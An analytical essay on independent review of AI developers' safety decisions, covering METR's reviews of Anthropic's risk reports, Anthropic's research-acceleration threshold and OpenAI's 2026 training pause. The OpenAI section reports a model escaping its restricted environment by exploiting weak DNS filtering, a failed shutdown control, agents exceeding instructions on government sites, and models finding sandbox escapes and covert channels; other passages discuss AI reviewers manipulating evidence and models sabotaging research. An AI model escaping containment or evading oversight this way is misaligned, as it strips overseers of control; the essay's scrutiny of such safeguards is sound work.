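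A developer could borrow part of this arrangement for the final test of a restricted model. Outsiders could run the test, apply a criterion the developer had already set, and give their verdict before the launch team saw the scores. The developer's engineers need earlier results to repair safeguards, but the developer could wait to see the scores from this last confirmatory test, when it has the strongest motive to find fault with an unwelcome result.

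### When a check is worth its cost

Independent review takes time and scarce expertise, so a commitment has to say when it is required. Halac and Yared's rule, with free choice up to a limit and a check beyond it, is best if checks are cheap enough. The saver in the earlier example shows how cheap that can be. Suppose a check could establish that this person's need was as great as it could be, and let them save 40% of their income instead of the 44% that the floor required. Their gain, in the units that the example maximises, would be

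1.5 ln(0.60/0.556) + ln(0.40/0.444) ≈ 0.010.

The check is worth only about 0.4% of their income here because the floor was nearly right. It would be worth far more if the floor were badly wrong. A permanent ban on a model, for example, would be badly wrong if the feared weapon turned out to be impossible to build. Cheap checks also allow a stricter limit from the start, since someone with a genuine need can still get past it.

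Halac and Yared found that when checks are expensive, the best rule may require them only for moderate requests. It allows some extreme choices without a check, on the reasoning that someone with a moderate need would not want to go that far even when tempted. That would be a poor rule for a developer, because a saver who doesn't need the money has some reason not to spend nearly all of it, while a developer under commercial pressure may find the fullest release the most attractive option.

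They also found that the simpler rule, a limit with an exception for verified need, is always best if the enforcer cannot commit to making a worse decision after a check than the findings justify. Reviewers of AI models probably can't make that commitment, because once they had established that a model was safe, they would find it hard to keep it restricted just to discourage frivolous requests. But the theory assumes that a check reveals the truth, and a real reviewer will sometimes clear an unsafe model. Each time a developer repeats a rejected request, the reviewer has another chance to make that mistake, so a limit on repeated requests matters as much as the quality of the check.

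### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a well-documented example of outside review at an AI developer, partly because METR publishes the terms. In a risk report, a developer assesses the danger its models pose and gives its reasons for proceeding. METR is funded by donations. It does not accept money from AI companies, or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models.

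An outside reviewer can find problems that a company has missed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a capability. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to conceal its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

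METR's review in spring 2026 covered the risk that models would automate scientific research, including research on AI. An appendix to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that METR and Anthropic had a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but called its evidence inadequate, and Anthropic still used neither power.

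A company's veto over publication can still distort what readers learn. If the company blocks critical reviews, readers will see only favourable ones. Even if it never uses the veto, a reviewer who hopes to publish may soften the wording. Anthropic reduced the first risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

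The veto was still in place in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic again made no redactions, and METR made some small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. The reviewers had begun before the company announced a new arrangement, and they expected different terms in future.

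Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, said that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Working inside the company makes it easier for reviewers to notice evidence that nobody thought to include in a report. But reviewers who spend weeks among the people whose judgment is in question could also come to share some of their assumptions.

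METR had meanwhile been independently assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models to test for itself. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

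The access let METR compare what the company said in private and in public. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company estimated the speedup at just under two times and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the company thought it was.

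The public could see much less of METR's own evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included an analysis of what might slow further progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

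| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| February 2026 report, section on automated research | Report, private supplement, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| August 2026 report, section on misalignment | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
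| Autumn 2026 assessment of research speed | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable because spreading such methods could increase the danger. But the best evidence about why research is speeding up will often also explain how to speed it up, so redacting for this reason removes the most useful evidence first. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

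A reader who cannot see the evidence can still use METR's verdict, as an outsider uses the developer's, by estimating how often METR would be wrong. But they know less about METR's likelihood ratio than the invented example assumed. A second reviewer with the same access would help. METR's account of how it protects confidential information (2026) says that it restricts the most sensitive material to the researchers directly involved, who refer to unreleased models by codename, so even their colleagues can offer only limited help in checking the work.

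METR takes no fee, which removes the motive that corrupted the Gujarat auditors, but it still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less next time. METR might also be biased in the other direction and too slow to accept that a model is safe, because it exists to warn of dangers from AI and some of its donors presumably support it for that reason. It publishes its disagreements claim by claim, so when the evidence is public, readers can judge whether it has that bias.

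### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets stricter rules for reviewers than most of these arrangements did. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The reviewing organisation's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on developers continuing to work with it. Anthropic chooses the reviewers but needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no shares in the company.

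Together, the reviewers must receive the whole report, except for redactions Anthropic must make to obey legal prohibitions or keep its legal rights. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. An agreement that let Anthropic veto a review would not meet this standard, so Anthropic promises reviewers more in this clause than METR had in spring or in its October review.

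However, the company has to follow the full procedure only when two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must leave out information that a reader would need to judge that conclusion. The second condition makes sense, since anyone can review a complete public report. The first is a problem for the kind of reversal discussed here, because if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it has no obligation to have anyone check. The Trust can still request a review, which partly solves the problem if its members know enough to ask.

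The timing of the review is also weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report and make the final decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. By then its leaders have committed themselves, so Lerner and Tetlock would expect them to defend their position. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, but even that could come after the executives' decision. The invented calculation assumed that the executives would wait for a reviewer's agreement, which the policy doesn't require.

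A clause better suited to reversals would require review whenever the company decides that a model once at or above a threshold is below it, or that the company may weaken a model's safeguards. The restriction would stay in place until the review ended. Somebody would also have to review a sample of decisions to keep restrictions, because a reviewer who sees only proposals to lift them can prevent false clearances but will never discover a needless delay.

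### Whether staff can talk to the reviewer

People inside the company often tell reviewers what to ask for, so it matters what those people are allowed to say. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside evaluator.

The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with the researcher raising safety concerns. The researcher says talking to the evaluator was part of the job, and that the company is protecting its own interests.

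An outsider who does not know what the researcher shared, or what the company had authorised, cannot tell which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and an employee can break a rule while telling a reviewer something it needs to know. But the effect on other staff does not depend entirely on who was right. Those unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell a reviewer less, and the reviewer would be unable to tell that anything was missing.

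A company can reduce this uncertainty by writing down, before a dispute, what its staff may tell a named reviewer and who can authorise more. Some of METR's earlier practices would also help, such as contacting staff privately and interviewing people who had not seen the company's official answers. Anthropic promises to share each final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version misrepresented it. It also promises to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. But reporting to the company is not the same as talking to an outsider, and an anonymous report about a small project may not stay anonymous for long.

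### Whether an AI model could be the reviewer

AI models could make review much cheaper, and they already do some of it. METR, for example, used Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data. Models are well suited to checks with a definite answer, such as comparing a report with the underlying test logs, searching for tests that the company ran but did not mention, or recalculating every figure. A model would have had a good chance of detecting that JPMorgan's spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of an average.

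A model's ability to judge an argument for safety is more doubtful. No one can use a log or formula to determine whether a test was hard enough or whether the argument leaves out a danger, so it is difficult even to measure how often the model is right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI reviewer was right 60% of the time about both safe and unsafe models. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, the same as the compromised reviewer's, and its agreement would raise the pressured developer's 44% to only 54%. A reviewer that was right 75% of the time would have a ratio of 3 and would raise it to 70%. Telling a weak reviewer from a useless one would also take many cases with known answers. On 50 cases, a model guessing at random would still score 60% or more about 10% of the time.

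Many AI reviews are easy to run, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. If a developer reports that 95 of a hundred copies agreed with its case, the hundredth review adds almost nothing to the first. Models from different companies may also share training data and methods. And if a developer's own model reviews the evidence about itself or its successor, the reviewer could be part of the danger. Anthropic warns in its policy that, with models that can automate research, much of the evidence about risk might be suspect because AI systems had manipulated it.

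Someone could test an AI reviewer before relying on it, which is rarely possible with a human panel. They could plant errors in old risk reports, such as a missing test or a wrong denominator, and count how many the model found and how many sound passages it wrongly rejected. Those counts would give a measured likelihood ratio for that kind of error. The test would be less informative about errors nobody knew how to plant, so a human reviewer with access to the original evidence would still have to decide whether the whole argument held up.

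## When a developer finds that a model is safe enough

In 2026 two developers made decisions of this kind and published enough about them for outsiders to apply the tests. In February, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research. In August it found that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and in November it declared that it had met that threshold after all. Between those two findings, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one had got out of a restricted environment, and resumed within two weeks.

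Only OpenAI's resumption was a plain reversal, since the company imposed a restriction and then lifted it. Anthropic's findings concern a slightly earlier stage, when a developer can no longer easily show that a model is below a threshold and has to decide whether to treat it as above.

### The survey that cleared Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic called the threshold AI R&D-4. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, sets out two requirements that would then apply. Anthropic would have to protect the model to its ASL-3 security standard. It would also have to make a written case that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

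Anthropic had planned to use automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, since a model that failed at short research tasks could hardly do a researcher's job. By February that no longer worked. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of tests. On another set, which included scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score below 0.6 would rule out the threshold, a cutoff that the designer of the tests had chosen by judgment.

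Crossing that threshold did not show that the model could replace a researcher, just as passing an easy biology test does not show that a model could help build a weapon. Anthropic therefore had good reason to look for other evidence. It relied mainly on a survey and on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work.

Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff on whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and helps it carry out long tasks). None of them believed that the model met this threshold, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). They thought that it could not manage itself through a week of loosely defined work, and that it knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a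 catastrophe from automated research was very low.

The system card is less conclusive. Anthropic thought a model with highly effective scaffolding might plausibly be close to the threshold, and said some of the people it surveyed felt this was already true of Opus 4.6. In one test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. Staff also used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyse their results under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this as a risk but thought it was small for this model.

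The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. One internal team had assessed the model's research ability, and another had criticised that team's report. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results, but METR's published review came after the release.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

Five of the 16 respondents did not at first give the reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR replied that the accurate summary was that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

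Following up with only the worried respondents can bias a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of the 16 really thought the model would meet the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misread the question. One of the four would mistakenly give a reassuring answer, and three of the other twelve would mistakenly give a worrying one, so six people would seem worried. Talking to those six would correct three mistakes but miss the person who mistakenly gave a reassuring answer. The final count would be three instead of four, even though every correction was right.

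METR treated the follow-ups as a minor problem. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. It was more concerned about the answer options, because the most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it. A 40% chance of danger justifies proceeding only if wrongly proceeding does less than one and a half times as much harm as needless caution, and few people would think that is true of a possible catastrophe.

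The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic put the name of the threshold in the title and told staff at the start that it would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out. The main question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. In Tetlock's experiments, people who knew their audience's views tended to shift towards them, and these respondents could see what their employer expected. METR also doubted that respondents could estimate such chances accurately, because its own trials had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

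Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for all other fields where automated research could be dangerous. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, since a model might become dangerous in biology or hacking first. METR also objected that Anthropic had asked only about full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

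METR wrote two versions of its review. In the original, it assessed the report as Anthropic issued it and counted the missing answer as a significant issue. In the update, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and make clear that the survey asked about only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, so it dropped those two complaints and kept the rest. METR recommends the original, and it is the right version for judging the decision, because Anthropic received both versions on 27 April, more than two months after it released the model.

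The verdict is the same in both versions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's evidence had been all it could rely on.

### A right conclusion and a sound process

METR changed its mind because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in the months since the release nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision in February. The company's conclusion was right, as far as anyone can tell, but the best evidence for it came from releasing the model.

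That is a tolerable way to learn about a product whose faults appear gradually and can be fixed, but it would be a poor way to learn that a model could cause a catastrophe.

An outsider can also learn very little about a method from a correct result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 models at this stage are below the threshold. A careful procedure clears 90% of those, while a worthless one clears every model. The careful procedure will correctly clear a model picked at random 86% of the time, and the worthless one will do so 95% of the time. So one correct clearance is slightly more likely to come from the worthless procedure. The careful one does better only on the five models over the threshold, and Opus 4.6 was almost certainly not one of those.

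For this reason, the developer's false-clearance rate matters more than whether it was right about a particular model. The survey seems unlikely to have stopped a dangerous model. Five of the 16 respondents were worried, but their answers did not stop this model because Anthropic treated them as something to clarify rather than as a result. A survey, like a test, needs a cutoff set in advance, such as the number of worried respondents at which the company could not rule out the threshold.

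Anthropic had, however, limited the harm that a mistake would do. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every more capable frontier model, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment like this one. Such a report makes a case about what a model might do if it worked against the company. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, days after the launch, and had released the model under ASL-3 security. It therefore took both precautions that the threshold called for, regardless of what the survey found. METR (2026) reviewed the report separately and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly.

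This works like the fixed floor described earlier. A developer that takes the precaution either way has much less reason to persuade itself that a model is below the line. But the promise did not cover the February risk report's wider claim that automated research posed very little risk, and that claim rested mainly on the survey.

METR's suggestions for the next survey would take little effort to follow. Anthropic could let people give any percentage, or at least add an option for chances below 1%. It could ask more people, word the questions neutrally, and record how long each person had used the model. METR also wanted figures that would give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic turned computing power into better models. Anthropic could also follow up with a random sample of the people who gave reassuring answers, which would expose mistakes in both directions.

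### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic applied an updated threshold for automated AI research. The updated threshold covered acceleration short of full automation, which METR had said was missing in February.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. A model could become able to do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for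 a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further.

Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling how much each researcher gets done. In the February survey, the median respondent estimated that using the model doubled productivity. Yet Anthropic's best estimate at the time, held with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

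Anthropic revealed in its August report that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It said its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration in research of less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, though it believed AI had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast.

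METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

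"Less than a factor of 2" is true of a pace of 1.97, but it would also have been true of 1.1. A pace of 1.97 falls short of a doubling by about eleven days of progress a year at the old rate, a gap too small for anyone to measure in research.

METR's own estimate from the autumn leaves wide uncertainty. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

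Much of the difference between the estimates came from the choice of models. Including models from every developer lowered METR's estimate to 1.4, which could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz writes that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. A developer that chose its analysis after seeing these figures could defend almost any answer. To prevent this, it would have to name the index, the baseline period and the set of models before calculating the result.

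The cause of the speedup is also uncertain, but it seems less likely to determine whether the threshold is met. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If both judgments are right, automation accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, as the threshold requires.

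Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. One reason may be the comparison with its fastest earlier progress. If the speedup in 2025 had causes other than AI, that period could count as the fastest progress without AI, which would raise the baseline. For instance, if progress in that period was 20% faster than the longer-run average, a rate 1.97 times the average would be only 1.64 times the rate in that period.

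The August finding was therefore defensible as a best guess. It would not have met a rule-out standard, because the estimate was just below the line and its margin of error was too wide to exclude a doubling of the pace. The decision depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did with Challenger.

Where that burden falls should depend partly on how much harm the precautions would do if they proved unnecessary. Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. As Zinner describes the policy, the company plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search those records for threats from both people and models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Suppose that taking these precautions needlessly would do a tenth as much harm as missing a dangerous acceleration. Anthropic should then hold off on them only if it is at least 91% sure that it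 has not met the threshold, and researchers who merely lean toward that view are much less sure than that.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic publicly revised its position over about two weeks in the prospectus for its planned share sale. In the first version, filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the 2 November version, it added that this had already occurred, and also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment and its review of the August report on 5 November.

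On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it said it was uncertain. The next day it said it had determined that the company met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the finding did not rest on what it had observed from current models, and it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of them as over the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

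The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so the finding did not require reinterpreting the rule. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waited for the scores would always act late.

But this wording also makes it hard to meet the threshold "imminently", because a developer that thinks it will probably see a doubling soon already expects one and so has already met the threshold. On 2 November Anthropic said only that it might meet the threshold, which is consistent with thinking this less likely than not. Eight days later it did expect a doubling. An outsider cannot tell whether its view changed because of a new internal result, METR's assessment, a closer reading of the policy, or its researchers' growing confidence in an opinion they had held since the summer.

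The same uncertainty affects the August finding. Anthropic supported it with indicators of the acceleration so far, but the important question in November was what the company expected from models it had not yet built. If its August forecasts already pointed to a doubling, it should have declared the threshold met then, whatever the measured pace. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the published assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. But she was writing in November, about evidence that included several more months of progress.

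The November finding may well be right, but its apparent inconvenience to Anthropic is weak evidence that it is. Anthropic accepted new duties and some alarming headlines, which makes the finding look like an admission against interest. But investors may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, and anyone who sells shares has a legal incentive to disclose risks early.

Outsiders can do little to check it directly. METR saw much of the relevant evidence and said that this evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models, among other material, before publication. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

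Anthropic could make the finding easier to test by giving a dated forecast to METR or to the trust that oversees Anthropic. For example, it could predict that scores on a named index would rise at more than twice the baseline rate over the following year. If they did not, the finding would have been a false alarm, and Anthropic would have a reason, stated in advance, to reverse it. Without such a forecast, if Anthropic later decided that it no longer expected a doubling, that decision would be as hard to judge as the original finding.

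### OpenAI's pause and resumption

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its restricted environment while working on a task that involved looking up information. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an account of OpenAI's own report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the model had used the search tool it was given and tried unsuccessfully to reach a search engine directly. It then exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. A shutdown control failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

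OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused the training and evaluation of its latest models, and any other use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers continued as usual. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) puts the decision on the 25th, hours after the company disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The pause therefore lasted either eleven days or about six.

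OpenAI said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It stated this condition while training was still stopped, which is better than explaining it afterwards. But the condition depended on the company's confidence rather than on a finding, and OpenAI did not say which safeguards it meant, how it would test them, or who would decide whether they were good enough. By the time of the announcement, it had already blocked the model's escape route in two independent layers of protection. Read literally, the condition required only that OpenAI be confident in safeguards it already had.

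OpenAI was more definite about the training run in which the escape happened. It promised not to restart that run and to begin a new one with further measures to keep the model to its task, because the model had escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it kept this promise. The new measures are also aimed at the model's tendency to look for escape routes, which blocking a single route would not change.

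OpenAI published a fuller account on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving the work into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. Those models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (sealed-off computers simulated in software), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. OpenAI deserves credit for running a test that could reveal problems and for publishing the problems it found. But its decision of 1 October should be judged only on what it had found and repaired by that date.

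No outside body is known to have confirmed that the safeguards were adequate before training resumed. OpenAI set the condition, decided it had been met, and later reported on its own work. OpenAI used its own models for some of the checking, but they are not independent reviewers.

This was not OpenAI's first pause of the year. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Training later resumed, and in September another model escaped. The earlier safeguards had not contained OpenAI's models, so the company's confidence deserved less weight the second time. This does not prove that the first resumption was a mistake, since OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than the earlier incidents and its monitoring caught the model quickly. OpenAI said that it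 expected to pause again as its models became more capable.

OpenAI does not seem to have simply cleared every model it built. In the same week, on 28 September, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay makes OpenAI's clearances more meaningful because it shows that the company sometimes withholds them. However, restraint also earned some credit that week, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and companies were under pressure to show that they could control their models.

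On 25 September, OpenAI could have set a firmer condition without adding much delay. It could have promised to resume once an outside team had spent a week trying and failing to reach the internet from the training environment, and once a halt order had stopped a running job in 59 out of 59 drills. Those drill results would show, with 95% confidence, that the order fails less than 5% of the time. OpenAI said in November that its central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At that speed, 59 drills would take about 35 minutes of waiting, plus setup time.

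The table compares the three cases, with the questions that outsiders cannot settle in the last row.

| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Pace of research at Anthropic, August and November 2026 | OpenAI's resumption, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Whether the model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | Whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress | Resume when "confident" of additional safeguards |
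| Who decided | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Reasons stated in advance | Partly: Anthropic set a rule-out score, then turned to a survey when the model exceeded it | Partly: the policy defines a doubling, but the answer varies with the analysis | Barely: no named safeguard, test or judge |
| Evidence threshold | Low: the most reassuring answer was "under 50%" | August: an estimate just below the line. November: a forecast | None stated |
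| Independent review | METR, after release: evidence inadequate, conclusion right | METR, after the August report: threshold plausibly crossed by 15 July | None known |
| Known since | No credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field | METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled, with wide uncertainty | OpenAI's own tests found further ways out of its environments |
| What the public record cannot settle | How far below 50% the staff's real estimates were | What Anthropic expected in August, and what changed its view by 10 November | Whether the safeguards in place on 1 October were adequate |

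## When a developer changes the rule or its reading

A developer whose model would breach a commitment can change the commitment instead of its assessment of the model. The model is as dangerous as before, and the developer might not claim otherwise, but the rule no longer requires the developer to stop. JPMorgan's investment office got back under its limit by changing how it measured risk. Changing the limit has the same effect and is harder to check, because nobody can test a rule against past losses as they could a risk model. Some rules deserve to change, as the recombinant DNA rules did.

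### A footnote changed eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have to meet. The standard, ASL-3, covered theft of a model's weights, and the change concerned theft by the company's own staff.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, committed the company to controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it to controls against only "basic insider risk", defined as the risk from people with no access to the systems that process the weights. The standard no longer covered anyone who had such access or could request it temporarily, because they now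 counted as "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the danger with biological weapons comes from many people using a model without its safeguards. That is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, than from theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, the main danger is that a model sabotages the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

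Anthropic could have made both arguments in March, since neither relies on a new test, incident or threat. The biological argument, that jailbreaks matter more than theft, also applies equally to theft by criminal gangs, whom the standard still included. Employees are few, but one is enough if they publish the weights. Anthropic may still have been right that guarding against trusted staff was not worth the effort at this level of danger.

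Karnofsky has since described confusion inside the company about what the standard demanded. Some staff thought it required that even skilled employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic did not mention lack of time in the changelog, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contributed to the change.

They also cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the March version. If it would have fallen short, its policy would have required interim measures of equal strength or, as a last resort, deleting the weights. Anthropic could have settled this by reporting its verdict under both versions, as psychologists can when they depart from a preregistered plan. The sample clause given earlier would have gone further and held Opus 4 to the March wording, because the model was almost certainly in training by then. Anthropic's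 log of policy updates (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision".

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

A developer can also keep the words of a commitment but dispute what they mean. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

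The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating California's SB 53. Fortune reported that the framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

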